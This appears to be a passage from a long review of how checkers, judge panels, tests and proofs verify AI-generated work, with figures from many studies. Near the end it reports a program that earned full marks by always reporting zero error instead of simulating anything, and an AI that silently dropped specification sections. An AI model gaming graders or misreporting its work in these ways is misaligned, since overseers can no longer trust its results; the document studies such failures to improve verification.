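| No limit | 100% | 79% | 90% |

With ten candidates, at least one is almost always correct, but the lenient checker leads to a wrong answer or none more than a fifth of the time. The strict checker has a higher maximum accuracy, but it often rejects every candidate when there are only a few. It becomes more accurate than the lenient checker at nine candidates.

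Error rates like these are realistic for recent checkers. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested checkers that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a phone or computer. On Android tasks, a judge model that reads images had α = 0.154 and β = 0.697. A checker that inspects the app before deciding what to test had α = 0.077 and β = 0.879. With a generator that is right 30% of the time, those rates give ceilings of 66% and 83%.

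The formula describes tasks of equal difficulty, so Iyengar averages it over tasks with different values of p. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, was right on 27% of its attempts at the MATH problems. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten attempts would have given 96% coverage. The actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

### Why more attempts can do harm

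When the generator can't solve a task, each further attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. Suppose the generator is right 60% of the time on half of the tasks and never right on the other half. With the lenient checker, the results are as follows.

| Candidates | Correct answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 7% | 20 points |
| 3 | 43% | 17% | 26 points |
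| 5 | 46% | 24% | 22 points |
| 10 | 47% | 36% | 11 points |

If a wrong report costs the company as much as a correct one earns, three attempts are best. If it costs four times as much, even one attempt loses money on average.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They used the original tests from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, as the checker and a much larger set of tests to establish which programs were correct. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they compared, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves.

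They also showed that a weak model can't always match a strong one by making more attempts. If 80% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, and the strong model is right 85% of the time on its first attempt, no number of attempts will make the weak model as accurate as the strong one.

### When more judges lower precision

Instead of paying for more candidates, the company could have several judges vote on each one. Let αₖ and βₖ be the rates at which a majority of k judges accepts wrong and correct answers. For a given task, precision depends on the judges only through the ratio of these rates. Iyengar shows that k judges therefore give a lower precision ceiling than one judge exactly when

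αₖ / α₁ > βₖ / β₁

Voting does harm if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. This can happen because a vote amplifies whatever most judges already think of an answer.

In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of fooling any given judge, and the rest have a 5% chance. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a very large panel that votes accepts 60%. If 90% of correct answers convince every judge and the others convince none, the acceptance rate for correct answers, β, is 0.9 with or without voting. If the generator is also right 40% of the time, precision falls from 56% with one judge to 50% with the panel.

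But a panel can accept more wrong answers than a single judge would and still have higher precision. If each correct answer instead has a 60% chance of convincing each judge, a very large panel accepts all of them, and precision rises from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar tested the condition with published verdicts from eight model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge, and the table shows the effect of taking the majority verdict from nine calls instead of the verdict from one.

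| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Multiplied by 1.05 | Multiplied by 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | Multiplied by 1.03 | Multiplied by 1.07 |
| Effect on the precision ceiling | Lower on 61% of tasks | Higher on 86% of tasks |
| Average ceiling | About 72% in both cases | Rose from 57% to 64% |
| Correct answers submitted | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

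On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting tended to confirm them. Voting did little harm, but eight of the nine calls were wasted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain grew with the number of candidates, from 1.2 points with four candidates to 4.8 with 64.

These gains come from comparing arrangements with the same number of candidates, so using nine calls also took more computation. In a separate comparison, Iyengar fixed the total budget and counted a judge's call as the same amount of computation as writing an answer. On GPQA, always using nine calls fell 3.8 points short of the best arrangement, and always using one fell 2.6 points short. Some extra checking was a better use of the budget there than more answers, but nine calls were never the best choice.

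### Rules that fail when the setting changes

Making a filter stricter takes no extra compute, but it can reduce the number of problems solved. Iyengar studied an agent that fixed real software issues from SWE-Bench Verified and a model that estimated whether each fix was right. When the agent had only one attempt, submitting its fix only if the estimate was at least 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

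The formula explains the loss, because with one candidate the chance of success is pβ, which can't be higher than p. Judging from the two percentages, the filter rejected about 23% of the correct fixes, and there was no second attempt to replace them. But the scoring counts a missing fix as no better than a wrong one. A company that could pass the rejected fixes to an engineer might still want the filter.

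To choose among such arrangements, Iyengar built a planner called SPLIT. It uses a pilot set of answers already marked right or wrong to estimate the quantities in the formula, then picks the arrangement with the highest predicted success. For the software agent, it used no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter filter with four or more. The table shows how far several rules fell below the best arrangement, averaged over different budgets.

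| Rule | A setting where it did better | A setting where it did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the strongest generator | 0.9 points (CodeContests) | 12.4 points (MATH) |
| One judge call per answer | 0.1 points (MATH-500) | 2.6 points (GPQA) |
| Nine judge calls per answer | 1.7 points (MATH-500) | 3.8 points (GPQA) |
| SPLIT | 0.02 points (GPQA) | 0.8 points (CodeContests) |

The largest loss is partly an artifact, because even one answer from the strongest generator exceeded the small budgets. Following the rule there meant submitting nothing, which nobody would do in practice. Still, the comparison shows that it can be worth generating several answers with a model that uses less of the budget for each. On the smallest budget, SPLIT generated three answers with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and got 36% of the problems right.

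Adding a second generator helps only if it does better than the first on tasks the first still fails. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80 across the 128 MATH problems, and both models solved the same 38 problems less than 5% of the time. Mixing them raised coverage by 1.6 points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if they had failed independently.

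Upgrading the generator can also cause the checker to miss a larger share of wrong answers. The original HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by this false-accept rate. Zhou and colleagues found a similar rise when models checked mathematics.

Iyengar presents the HumanEval result as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but Stroebl and colleagues measured a different quantity, the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as generators get stronger. Both results can hold. If a weak model is right 20% of the time and the tests pass 5% of its wrong programs, 17% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests pass 31% of its wrong programs, only 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

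Checkers that give a score are easier to adjust than tests that pass or fail a program. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed more of the wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine still did. A company that changes its generator should therefore measure α again and reset the threshold.

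SPLIT is hard to use mainly because it needs a pilot. In most of the tests, the planner had 32 marked answers to each of dozens or hundreds of tasks. For the quarterly report, accountants would have to mark many versions of many past reports. The planner only needs to rank the arrangements correctly, so its estimates don't have to be very accurate. On MATH, its largest error in predicting success averaged 11 points, but its choices were only 0.5 points below the best.

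The pilot has to resemble the later work. When Iyengar used the 16 oldest of 175 software agents to predict how many issues the newer ones would solve, the predictions were far too low. The planner's data come mostly from 2024 and 2025 models, so the settings it chose may not suit current models.

### Whether to buy answers or checks first

Sometimes a company can skip checking and take the most common of many answers. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared voting with checking on a matched budget. In their main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 256 answers to each of 128 MATH problems. A copy of the model, trained to check answers, scored each one up to 32 times. They allowed twice as many tokens for a check as for an answer, so S answers with V checks each cost as much as

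S × (1 + 2V)

unchecked answers. One answer with 32 checks costs as much as 65 answers without any.

Earlier comparisons had left out the computation used for checking, which made checking look more efficient than voting. When both methods had the same budget, voting did better until that budget became large. Checking needed eight times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. The pattern was the same on harder problems with QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length. There, checking needed four times as much computation to match voting and 16 times as much for a gain of 2.5%.

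Voting stopped improving after about 128 answers. If the correct answer is rare, more answers won't make it the most common one, but a good checker can still find it. So checking helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement over voting of up to 30%.

For budgets large enough to make checking worthwhile, Singhi and colleagues advise increasing the number of answers faster than the number of checks on each. For one model, the best number of answers grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per answer grew as the budget to the power 0.39. At those rates, a budget ten times as large is best split between about 3.7 times as many answers and about 2.5 times as many checks on each. For two other models, the exponents were 0.75 for answers and 0.32 for checks, and 0.69 for answers and 0.43 for checks.

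All three pairs come from MATH problems, and the advice doesn't work equally well on every task. Iyengar adapted the first pair into a rule for judge calls. The rule scored within 0.05 points of the best arrangement on MATH-500 but 1.2 points below the best on GPQA, where extra calls helped more.

Improving each check may help more than running more checks. Singhi and colleagues' trained checker reached the same accuracy as an untrained copy with as little as one sixteenth of the computation. But a more expensive check isn't necessarily better. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro with little reasoning outscored GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, for about 5% of the cost. That test used only ten basic examples, which is too few to rank the two models, but the result is a reason to try the cheaper setting first.

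Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. The company could use voting to choose a growth figure from 100 drafts, but not to choose a whole report.

### Stopping early and moving the savings

The system can generate candidates one at a time and stop when the checker accepts one, because another accepted candidate for the same task would be no more likely to be correct. In the example with up to ten candidates and the lenient checker, the generator would write 2.9 candidates on average, and the chance of success would still be 78%.

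Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, using measured error rates. Stopping at the first accepted program used 5% to 25% less of the budget with about the same success rate. Spending the savings on unsolved problems, and choosing the generator again after each failure, raised the share solved by an average of 0.56 percentage points, and from 15.3% to 16.0% on the largest budget. The gain was small because no generator could solve most of the problems.

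Extra attempts are worth most on tasks of intermediate difficulty. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, then the chance that the first k attempts fail and the next one succeeds is

p(1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt at a task has probability p of succeeding, adding one more attempt to a plan with k attempts raises the chance of solving the task most when p is 1/(k + 1). In a plan that already includes ten attempts, an eleventh adds 3.5 percentage points if p is 9%. It adds no more than 0.1 points if p is 50%, because the task is almost certainly solved by then, or if p is 0.1%, because the task is very unlikely to be solved even with another attempt.

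Many systems give the most attempts to the hardest tasks. In a survey of 221 papers, Bae's *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found at least 13 that recommend this. On sets of tasks that a model mostly failed, the best rule favoring hard tasks achieved at most 13% of the possible gain over giving every task the same number of attempts, even when Bae supplied the true success rates.

A system that can check its answers still needs information about which unsolved tasks are worth more attempts. No method that Bae tried without that information did better than giving each unsolved task one attempt in turn. Using records of how often a related model had solved the same tasks raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%.

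Most of that gain depended on a very accurate checker. A false-accept rate of 2% cut the gain by about 40%, and a rate of 5% nearly eliminated it, because work on a task stops once the checker accepts a wrong answer. When a model rarely solves a task, even a low false-accept rate can let through more wrong answers than correct ones. These results come mostly from small, older models with very low success rates, and a stronger generator could tolerate more false accepts.

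A company can save on checks as well as answers if it has a cheap way to rank candidates before an expensive final check. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, derive the cheapest policy when the final check is always right. Let h be a candidate's chance of being correct, given its cheap score. The system should run the final check only if h is above a break-even value τ, which satisfies

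cost of a check × average of max(h − τ, 0) = τ × cost of a candidate

Suppose a candidate answer costs $1 and a final check costs $10. A fifth of candidates get a high score and are correct half the time, while the rest are correct 5% of the time. The break-even probability of being correct is then one third, so only the high-scoring candidates are worth checking. Finding a correct answer this way costs $30 on average, compared with $79 for checking every candidate.

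In practice, nobody knows these probabilities beforehand, so Dughmi and colleagues designed a method that starts with a few candidates and checks, then gradually increases both until it finds a correct answer. The best fixed numbers of candidates and checks cost 2.9 times as much as this method on competition mathematics and 5.5 times as much on programming. However, the tests included only tasks for which the generator had produced at least one correct answer. The method also needs a final check that makes no mistakes, which a company can't expect from a model reading a financial report.

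### Tests on models from 2026

Newer models still have difficulty choosing the right answer. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model score pairs of recorded agent runs on command-line tasks. The successful run scored higher in 74.7% of pairs when the model evaluated each pair once, and in 77.4% when it evaluated each pair 16 times.

Kwok and colleagues also reduced the number of comparisons needed to choose among many runs. Their method first compares each run with two others, then compares all the runs with a few leaders. With 20 runs and two leaders, this takes 57 comparisons instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair.

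*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this kind of selection helps two current coding models on the 500 issues in SWE-Bench Verified. The paper compared selection with a cheaper method, in which a small trained checker scores each action before the agent takes it. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the checker picks one. Costs in the table are relative to one unchecked run.

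| Arrangement | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no checks | 75.5% | 1 | 72.6% | 1 |
| Three runs, a model picks one | 75.9% | 3.5 | 74.3% | 4.2 |
| Three runs, perfect choice | 82.2% | 3 | 80.6% | 3 |
| One run, alternatives at under 4% of steps | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

With MiniMax, three runs contained enough correct fixes to add 6.7 points, but having a model choose among them added only 0.4. Comparing alternatives at a few selected steps added more and cost much less. With DeepSeek, this method matched the result of three runs at about a quarter of the cost. Comparing alternatives at every step did no better than comparing them at selected steps, and it cost at least twice as much as an unchecked run.

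The gains of 1.7 points are uncertain because results varied by about a point between repetitions. Zou and colleagues also did not count the resources used to run the small checker, so the true totals are somewhat higher.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a GPT-5.6 model to choose among five runs on each of 89 command-line tasks. All five runs succeeded on 50 tasks and all five failed on three, so the choice mattered on only 36. The model chose a successful run on 24 of those 36 tasks when it scored recorded runs with Kwok and colleagues' method. It did so on 30 when it worked out what each task required and ran its own checks on the finished result.

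The comparison somewhat favors the second method, because Sun and colleagues gave it credit whenever a successful run was among those tied for first place. A real system would have to submit just one of the tied runs.

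## Checks that rest on different evidence

When Sun and colleagues' checker tried out the finished work, it gained evidence that the recorded runs didn't contain.

A second check is usefully independent if it catches errors the existing checks pass, without rejecting too much correct work. Its overall accuracy can be a poor guide to this. Suppose the company's first gate passes all 500 correct reports and 150 of the 500 wrong ones. The company can add one of two checkers, neither of which rejects any correct reports.

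| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all wrong reports it passes | 20% | 50% |
| Share it passes of the 150 that got past the first gate | 60% | 10% |
| Wrong reports left after both gates | 90 | 15 |
| Precision | 84.7% | 97.1% |

Checker A catches more errors overall, but the first gate catches most of them anyway. To choose between the two checkers, the company should test both on wrong reports that its current checks have passed.

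### What a new check can change

The table lists the ways a new check can differ from the existing ones, ordered roughly from the smallest change to the largest, with examples from the quarterly report.

| What changes | An error it could catch | An error it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A wrong subtotal, if the first prompt asked only about wording | A deposit that the model believes is revenue |
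| Model family | An accounting rule that one family has learned wrongly | A rule that no family has learned |
| Kind of model | A false claim that a model talks itself into while reasoning | A company convention that nobody has told any model |
| Material consulted | A deposit that the accounts label as a sale, if the checker reads the contract | A contract term that the checker misunderstands |
| Method: running code | A total that doesn't match the ledger | The deposit, if the code adds up everything labeled as revenue |
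| Method: machine-checked proof | A formula in the reporting software that fails only for unusual accounts | A definition of revenue that includes deposits |
| Method: human expert | A figure that follows the written rules but misleads investors | A wrong entry among thousands that the expert has no time to read |

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared small changes of this kind, again using 30 artifacts with planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the artifacts. Its F1 score was 27.1% when it reviewed them in the conversation that produced them and 28.6% in a fresh session, a difference that could be due to chance. Changing the model helped more. Two reviews by fresh sessions of Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one of these reviews plus one by another developer's model found 56.7%.

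But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer, whether or not its errors were different. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

Adding a reviewer from a new model family helps only if it has relevant knowledge that the first model lacks. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, had four AI reviewers check five short programs five times each, with one bug planted in each program. One program had swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap in all five reviews, while Claude missed it every time and stated the swapped values as the official rule. Another program broke a medical coding rule about which codes can be the main diagnosis, and all four reviewers missed the error in all 20 reviews.

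The material that a reviewer sees can matter as much as the model. In an earlier test, Zietsman found that descriptions inside the programs stated the conventions that the bugs broke, so Claude could compare the code with them. With neutral descriptions, Claude missed a bug in an interest rate calculation in all five reviews. It questioned whether the data were in order but judged the calculation correct. These tests are tiny and use planted bugs, so they illustrate what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

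Agents often have evidence of an error and don't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that in 72% of 95 failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A checker that reads the material the worker ignored might therefore catch many errors, even if both are the same model. The 72% may be too high, though, because the model that labeled the runs knew they had failed, and contradictions are easier to see in hindsight.

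### A different kind of judge with the same errors

Language models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Decision models take a question with a fixed set of permitted answers and return a probability for each answer, without writing any text. It seems reasonable to expect the two kinds of model to make different mistakes.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All the judges scored the same essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, 5,003 judgments in total, and the researchers compared the verdicts with human ones.

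The decision models were good substitutes for language models. Jev was significantly more accurate than a language model in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. It did all the work for about six cents, while the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much.

The three language models were much less useful as a second opinion. The researchers took the 84 errors that Jev was most confident about, 12 from each of seven sets of texts, and looked at what the models had said about the same items.

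| | Jev | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Language models' verdicts that repeated its confident errors | 96.0% | 86.5% |
| Expected if the errors were independent | 50.3% | 47.9% |

Rao and Callison-Burch calculated the expected rate from how often each language model judge gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human score. The rate is high because all the judges had similar tendencies, such as scoring lower than people did.

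This overlap limits how much accuracy a company can gain from a cascade, in which a cheap judge handles the items it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. A cascade can be more accurate than its expensive judge only on items that the cheap judge keeps and gets right but the expensive judge would get wrong. With Jev as the first judge, the best cascade for each of the seven sets had at most 14 such items. Even when the researchers used the human scores to choose the confidence threshold, no cascade with the inexpensive language models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. But on most sets, a cascade that matched the best language model cost less than half as much.

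The Decider was a partial exception. On essays by English learners, it matched the human score about 51% of the time, compared with 30% for the best language model. The language models also didn't repeat its confident errors more than expected. Adding a language model still didn't help on these essays, because the Decider alone was more accurate than any cascade.

The human scores may explain some of the shared errors. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that weren't in the criteria the judges read. If so, the judges all lacked that information, and a new kind of model reading the same text would too. Shared training is another possible cause, since the Decider's developers used a GPT-5.6 model to label some of its training data.

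### When one vote can change the result

A check that uses different evidence may still have no effect if it gets only one vote on a panel. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models vote on whether each of 3,241 programs was correct, then replaced one model's vote with the result of running the program on a fifth of its tests.

The panel became more accurate with the tests, even though they added no independence by the usual measure. It had 2.61 effective votes without the tests and 2.57 with them. The tests' errors correlated with the judges' errors at 0.31, slightly above the 0.28 correlation between the judges' own errors.

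| | Seven judges | Tests replace one judge |
|---|---|---|
| All programs | 82.4% | 84.3% |
| Programs with a 4–3 vote | 62.1% | 73.3% |
| All other programs | 86.4% | 86.4% |

The last row follows from arithmetic, because replacing one vote changes the count by at most one. If five of the seven judges call a program correct, at least four still do after the replacement, so the majority stays the same. Only a 4–3 vote can flip, and 16.2% of the programs had one. The accuracy gain of 11.2 points on those programs becomes 1.8 points when averaged over all programs.

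The effective number of votes also averages the similarity of errors over every program, including the 84% where the new vote couldn't change the panel's decision. But the value of a replacement vote depends on whether it is right when the panel is closely divided. Gains on close votes were similar with nine judges (10.4 points) and larger on a set of harder programming problems (23.3 points).

The company could run the tests only after a close vote and let them decide it. In Shu's data this raised accuracy to 85.6%. But the tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, and the best single judge was right 87.2% of the time. The panel was therefore worth keeping only if the company needed one for some other reason. Of the panel's 569 wrong verdicts, 370 came from votes that weren't close, so replacing a single vote could not have corrected them.

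This is a good reason to make a check with better evidence a gate, whose approval is required. If four of five judges accept the financial report and the fifth has read the customer's contract, the fifth can't stop the report with one vote but could as a gate.

The experiment makes the tests look better than they might be elsewhere. The full set of tests defined which programs were correct, so the partial set could never reject a correct one. The experiment also doesn't show that independence caused the gain. When Shu simulated signals with the same accuracy but random errors, the average gain on close votes was 14.6 points, more than the real tests achieved. The real tests were less accurate on the programs that divided the judges.

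### Looking for an error and then checking it

A company with few accountants may want a checker that removes as many wrong reports as possible but almost never discards a correct one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, call this one-sided verification. They cap the false-alarm rate at a level such as 5% and try to minimize the false-accept rate within that limit.

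Repeated voting asks a model the same broad question many times: is this solution correct? Their method, OSVerify, divides the job in two.

1. A proposer reads the whole solution, then smaller and smaller parts of it, and lists possible errors.
2. A validator reads the full solution with one proposed error at a time and decides whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. It does this 16 times for each proposed error.
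3. The system rejects the solution if any one error gets enough votes.

The table shows the share of wrong mathematical proofs that each method rejected when false alarms were limited to 5%. The model was gpt-oss-120b in every role, and the last column uses a validator with extra training.

| Proofs | 16 votes | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
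| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On the Putnam proofs, OSVerify lowered the false-accept rate from 0.62 to 0.30, so experts would have about half as many wrong proofs to read.

More votes didn't close the gap. In a separate test on the Putnam proofs, going from 16 votes to 64 changed the share of wrong solutions rejected from 41.4% to 39.7%. That is a drop from 24 to 23 of the 58 wrong solutions, which is too small to show that extra votes do harm, but the company would have paid for 48 more readings of every solution and gained nothing. It also couldn't reject a proof after any single objection, as Huang and colleagues did, because that broke the 5% limit.

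OSVerify is an exception to the order in the table of possible changes because it changes only the task, not the model or the material, yet produces a large gain. This may be because judging a specific objection is easier than finding one. On the research problems, gpt-oss-120b gave a wrong proof a worse score than a correct one 68% of the time. When it judged named errors, it ranked a serious error above a minor or imaginary one 90% of the time. But OSVerify can't supply knowledge the model lacks. For example, a proposer that mistakes a deposit for revenue is unlikely to list the deposit as an error.

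OSVerify also rejected more wrong proofs than voting when both used the same number of tokens, so the gain doesn't come only from more computation. A more serious concern is that Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds in the main results using the same proofs on which they measured success. They also ran a fairer test, with thresholds chosen using 100 other correct proofs. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 wrong Putnam proofs and two of the 50 correct ones. Voting rejected nothing at the 5% target. At a looser target of 10%, it rejected 17 wrong proofs and one correct one.

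### Tests and proofs can check the wrong thing

A fluent explanation doesn't affect the result of a code or proof checker, but these checkers only compare work with a specification, which states what the work should do. If the company's specification counts every customer payment as revenue, the reporting software could pass all its tests, and even come with a machine-checked proof, and still report growth of 12%.

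Mistakes can also enter between the specification and the test. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, built tasks in which models restore old software or rebuild industrial programs from public specifications, and hidden programs grade the results. While building and auditing these graders, the researchers found 28 defects, of which 24 caused correct work to be rejected and two caused wrong work to be accepted. In 27 of the 28 cases, the researchers had first blamed the model being graded.

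The researchers solved each task exactly as its specification instructed and found that the graders included four accuracy targets the prescribed methods couldn't reach.

Another grader relied on the error reported by the program it was grading. The task was to simulate fluid flow, and a 134-line program got full marks without simulating anything. It copied formulas from the specification and always reported an error of zero. The grader should have calculated the error from the program's output. For the financial report, the equivalent mistake would be accepting the generator's statement that the totals match the ledger.

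A test also needs an oracle, a source of expected answers. In several tasks the oracle was a program the researchers had written, and they tested the grader by running the same program through it. This check always passed because it compared the oracle with itself, so it could not reveal a timing error in one of the oracles. The researchers noticed the error only when three models produced identical logs that were all one step earlier than expected. They recommend including at least one test whose answer someone has worked out by hand.

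Agreement among models was a useful warning here, but it didn't prove the oracle wrong. In another case, four models agreed on an area that differed from the expected answer, but the expected answer was right. The program that produced it had repaired a self-intersecting shape before measuring its area, while the grader had not.

When a model writes the test, its misunderstandings can carry over into the code. In one example from *VerifierBench* (2026), a customer's location should change but the name and email should stay the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's test couldn't read the customer's profile and rejected all six correct results. Claude Opus 4.8's test accepted all six but also 12 of the 18 wrong results, because it didn't adequately check the name and email. At those rates, passing Claude's test would multiply the odds that a result is correct by only 1.5. Kimi K3's test accepted two of the wrong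 results.

Widely used tests have similar faults. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 software problems that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or instructions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected working solutions. The audit covered only problems the model struggled with, so the rates for the whole benchmark are probably lower. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken.

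Work can also pass tests even though an expert would reject it. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so current agents that can revise their work may do better.

### Who checks the specification

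Zietsman argues that developers should write precise specifications first, test against them automatically, and use AI reviewers mainly for what the tests can't cover. In the experiment with five planted bugs, tests based on the written rules caught every bug, including the medical coding error that all four reviewers missed. But whoever wrote the tests already knew where the bugs were, an advantage a company wouldn't have.

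Zietsman also lists five kinds of defect that escape such tests:

- The requirement is clear, but nobody has written it down.
- There are too many combinations to specify them all.
- The problem appears only when the system is running, as when a network partly fails.
- The code works but doesn't fit the design of the larger system.
- The specification is wrong.

If a specification is wrong, more testing against it only confirms the mistake. Someone who knows what the work is for has to compare the specification with that purpose. For the quarterly report, an accountant could approve the rule on customer deposits once, which would take far less time than checking every entry.

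Even then, the software still has to implement the rule. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, a developer reviewed the specification and a proof instead of reading the AI's code line by line. This worked well in both versions of the system, but once specifications grew past a few pages, the AI sometimes silently dropped tasks or whole sections. If a model writes both the software and the tests and omits the rule on deposits from both, no test will reveal the omission.

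Experts also make mistakes. Nie and colleagues rechecked 42 proofs that experts had marked as correct in Hard2Verify and found that five were wrong. OSVerify also found an error in a draft number theory paper that had survived human review and 12 rounds of review by leading AI models. This is a single case, and there is no count of any errors OSVerify missed in the paper.

Tests and reviewers fail in different ways, so using both can help. *R2E-Gym* (2025) chose among several AI-written software fixes by combining test results with scores from a model that read the agents' work without running it. The combination improved more than either method alone as the number of candidate fixes grew. For the quarterly report, software could recalculate growth from the ledger while a checker with access to the contracts decides which payments count as revenue.
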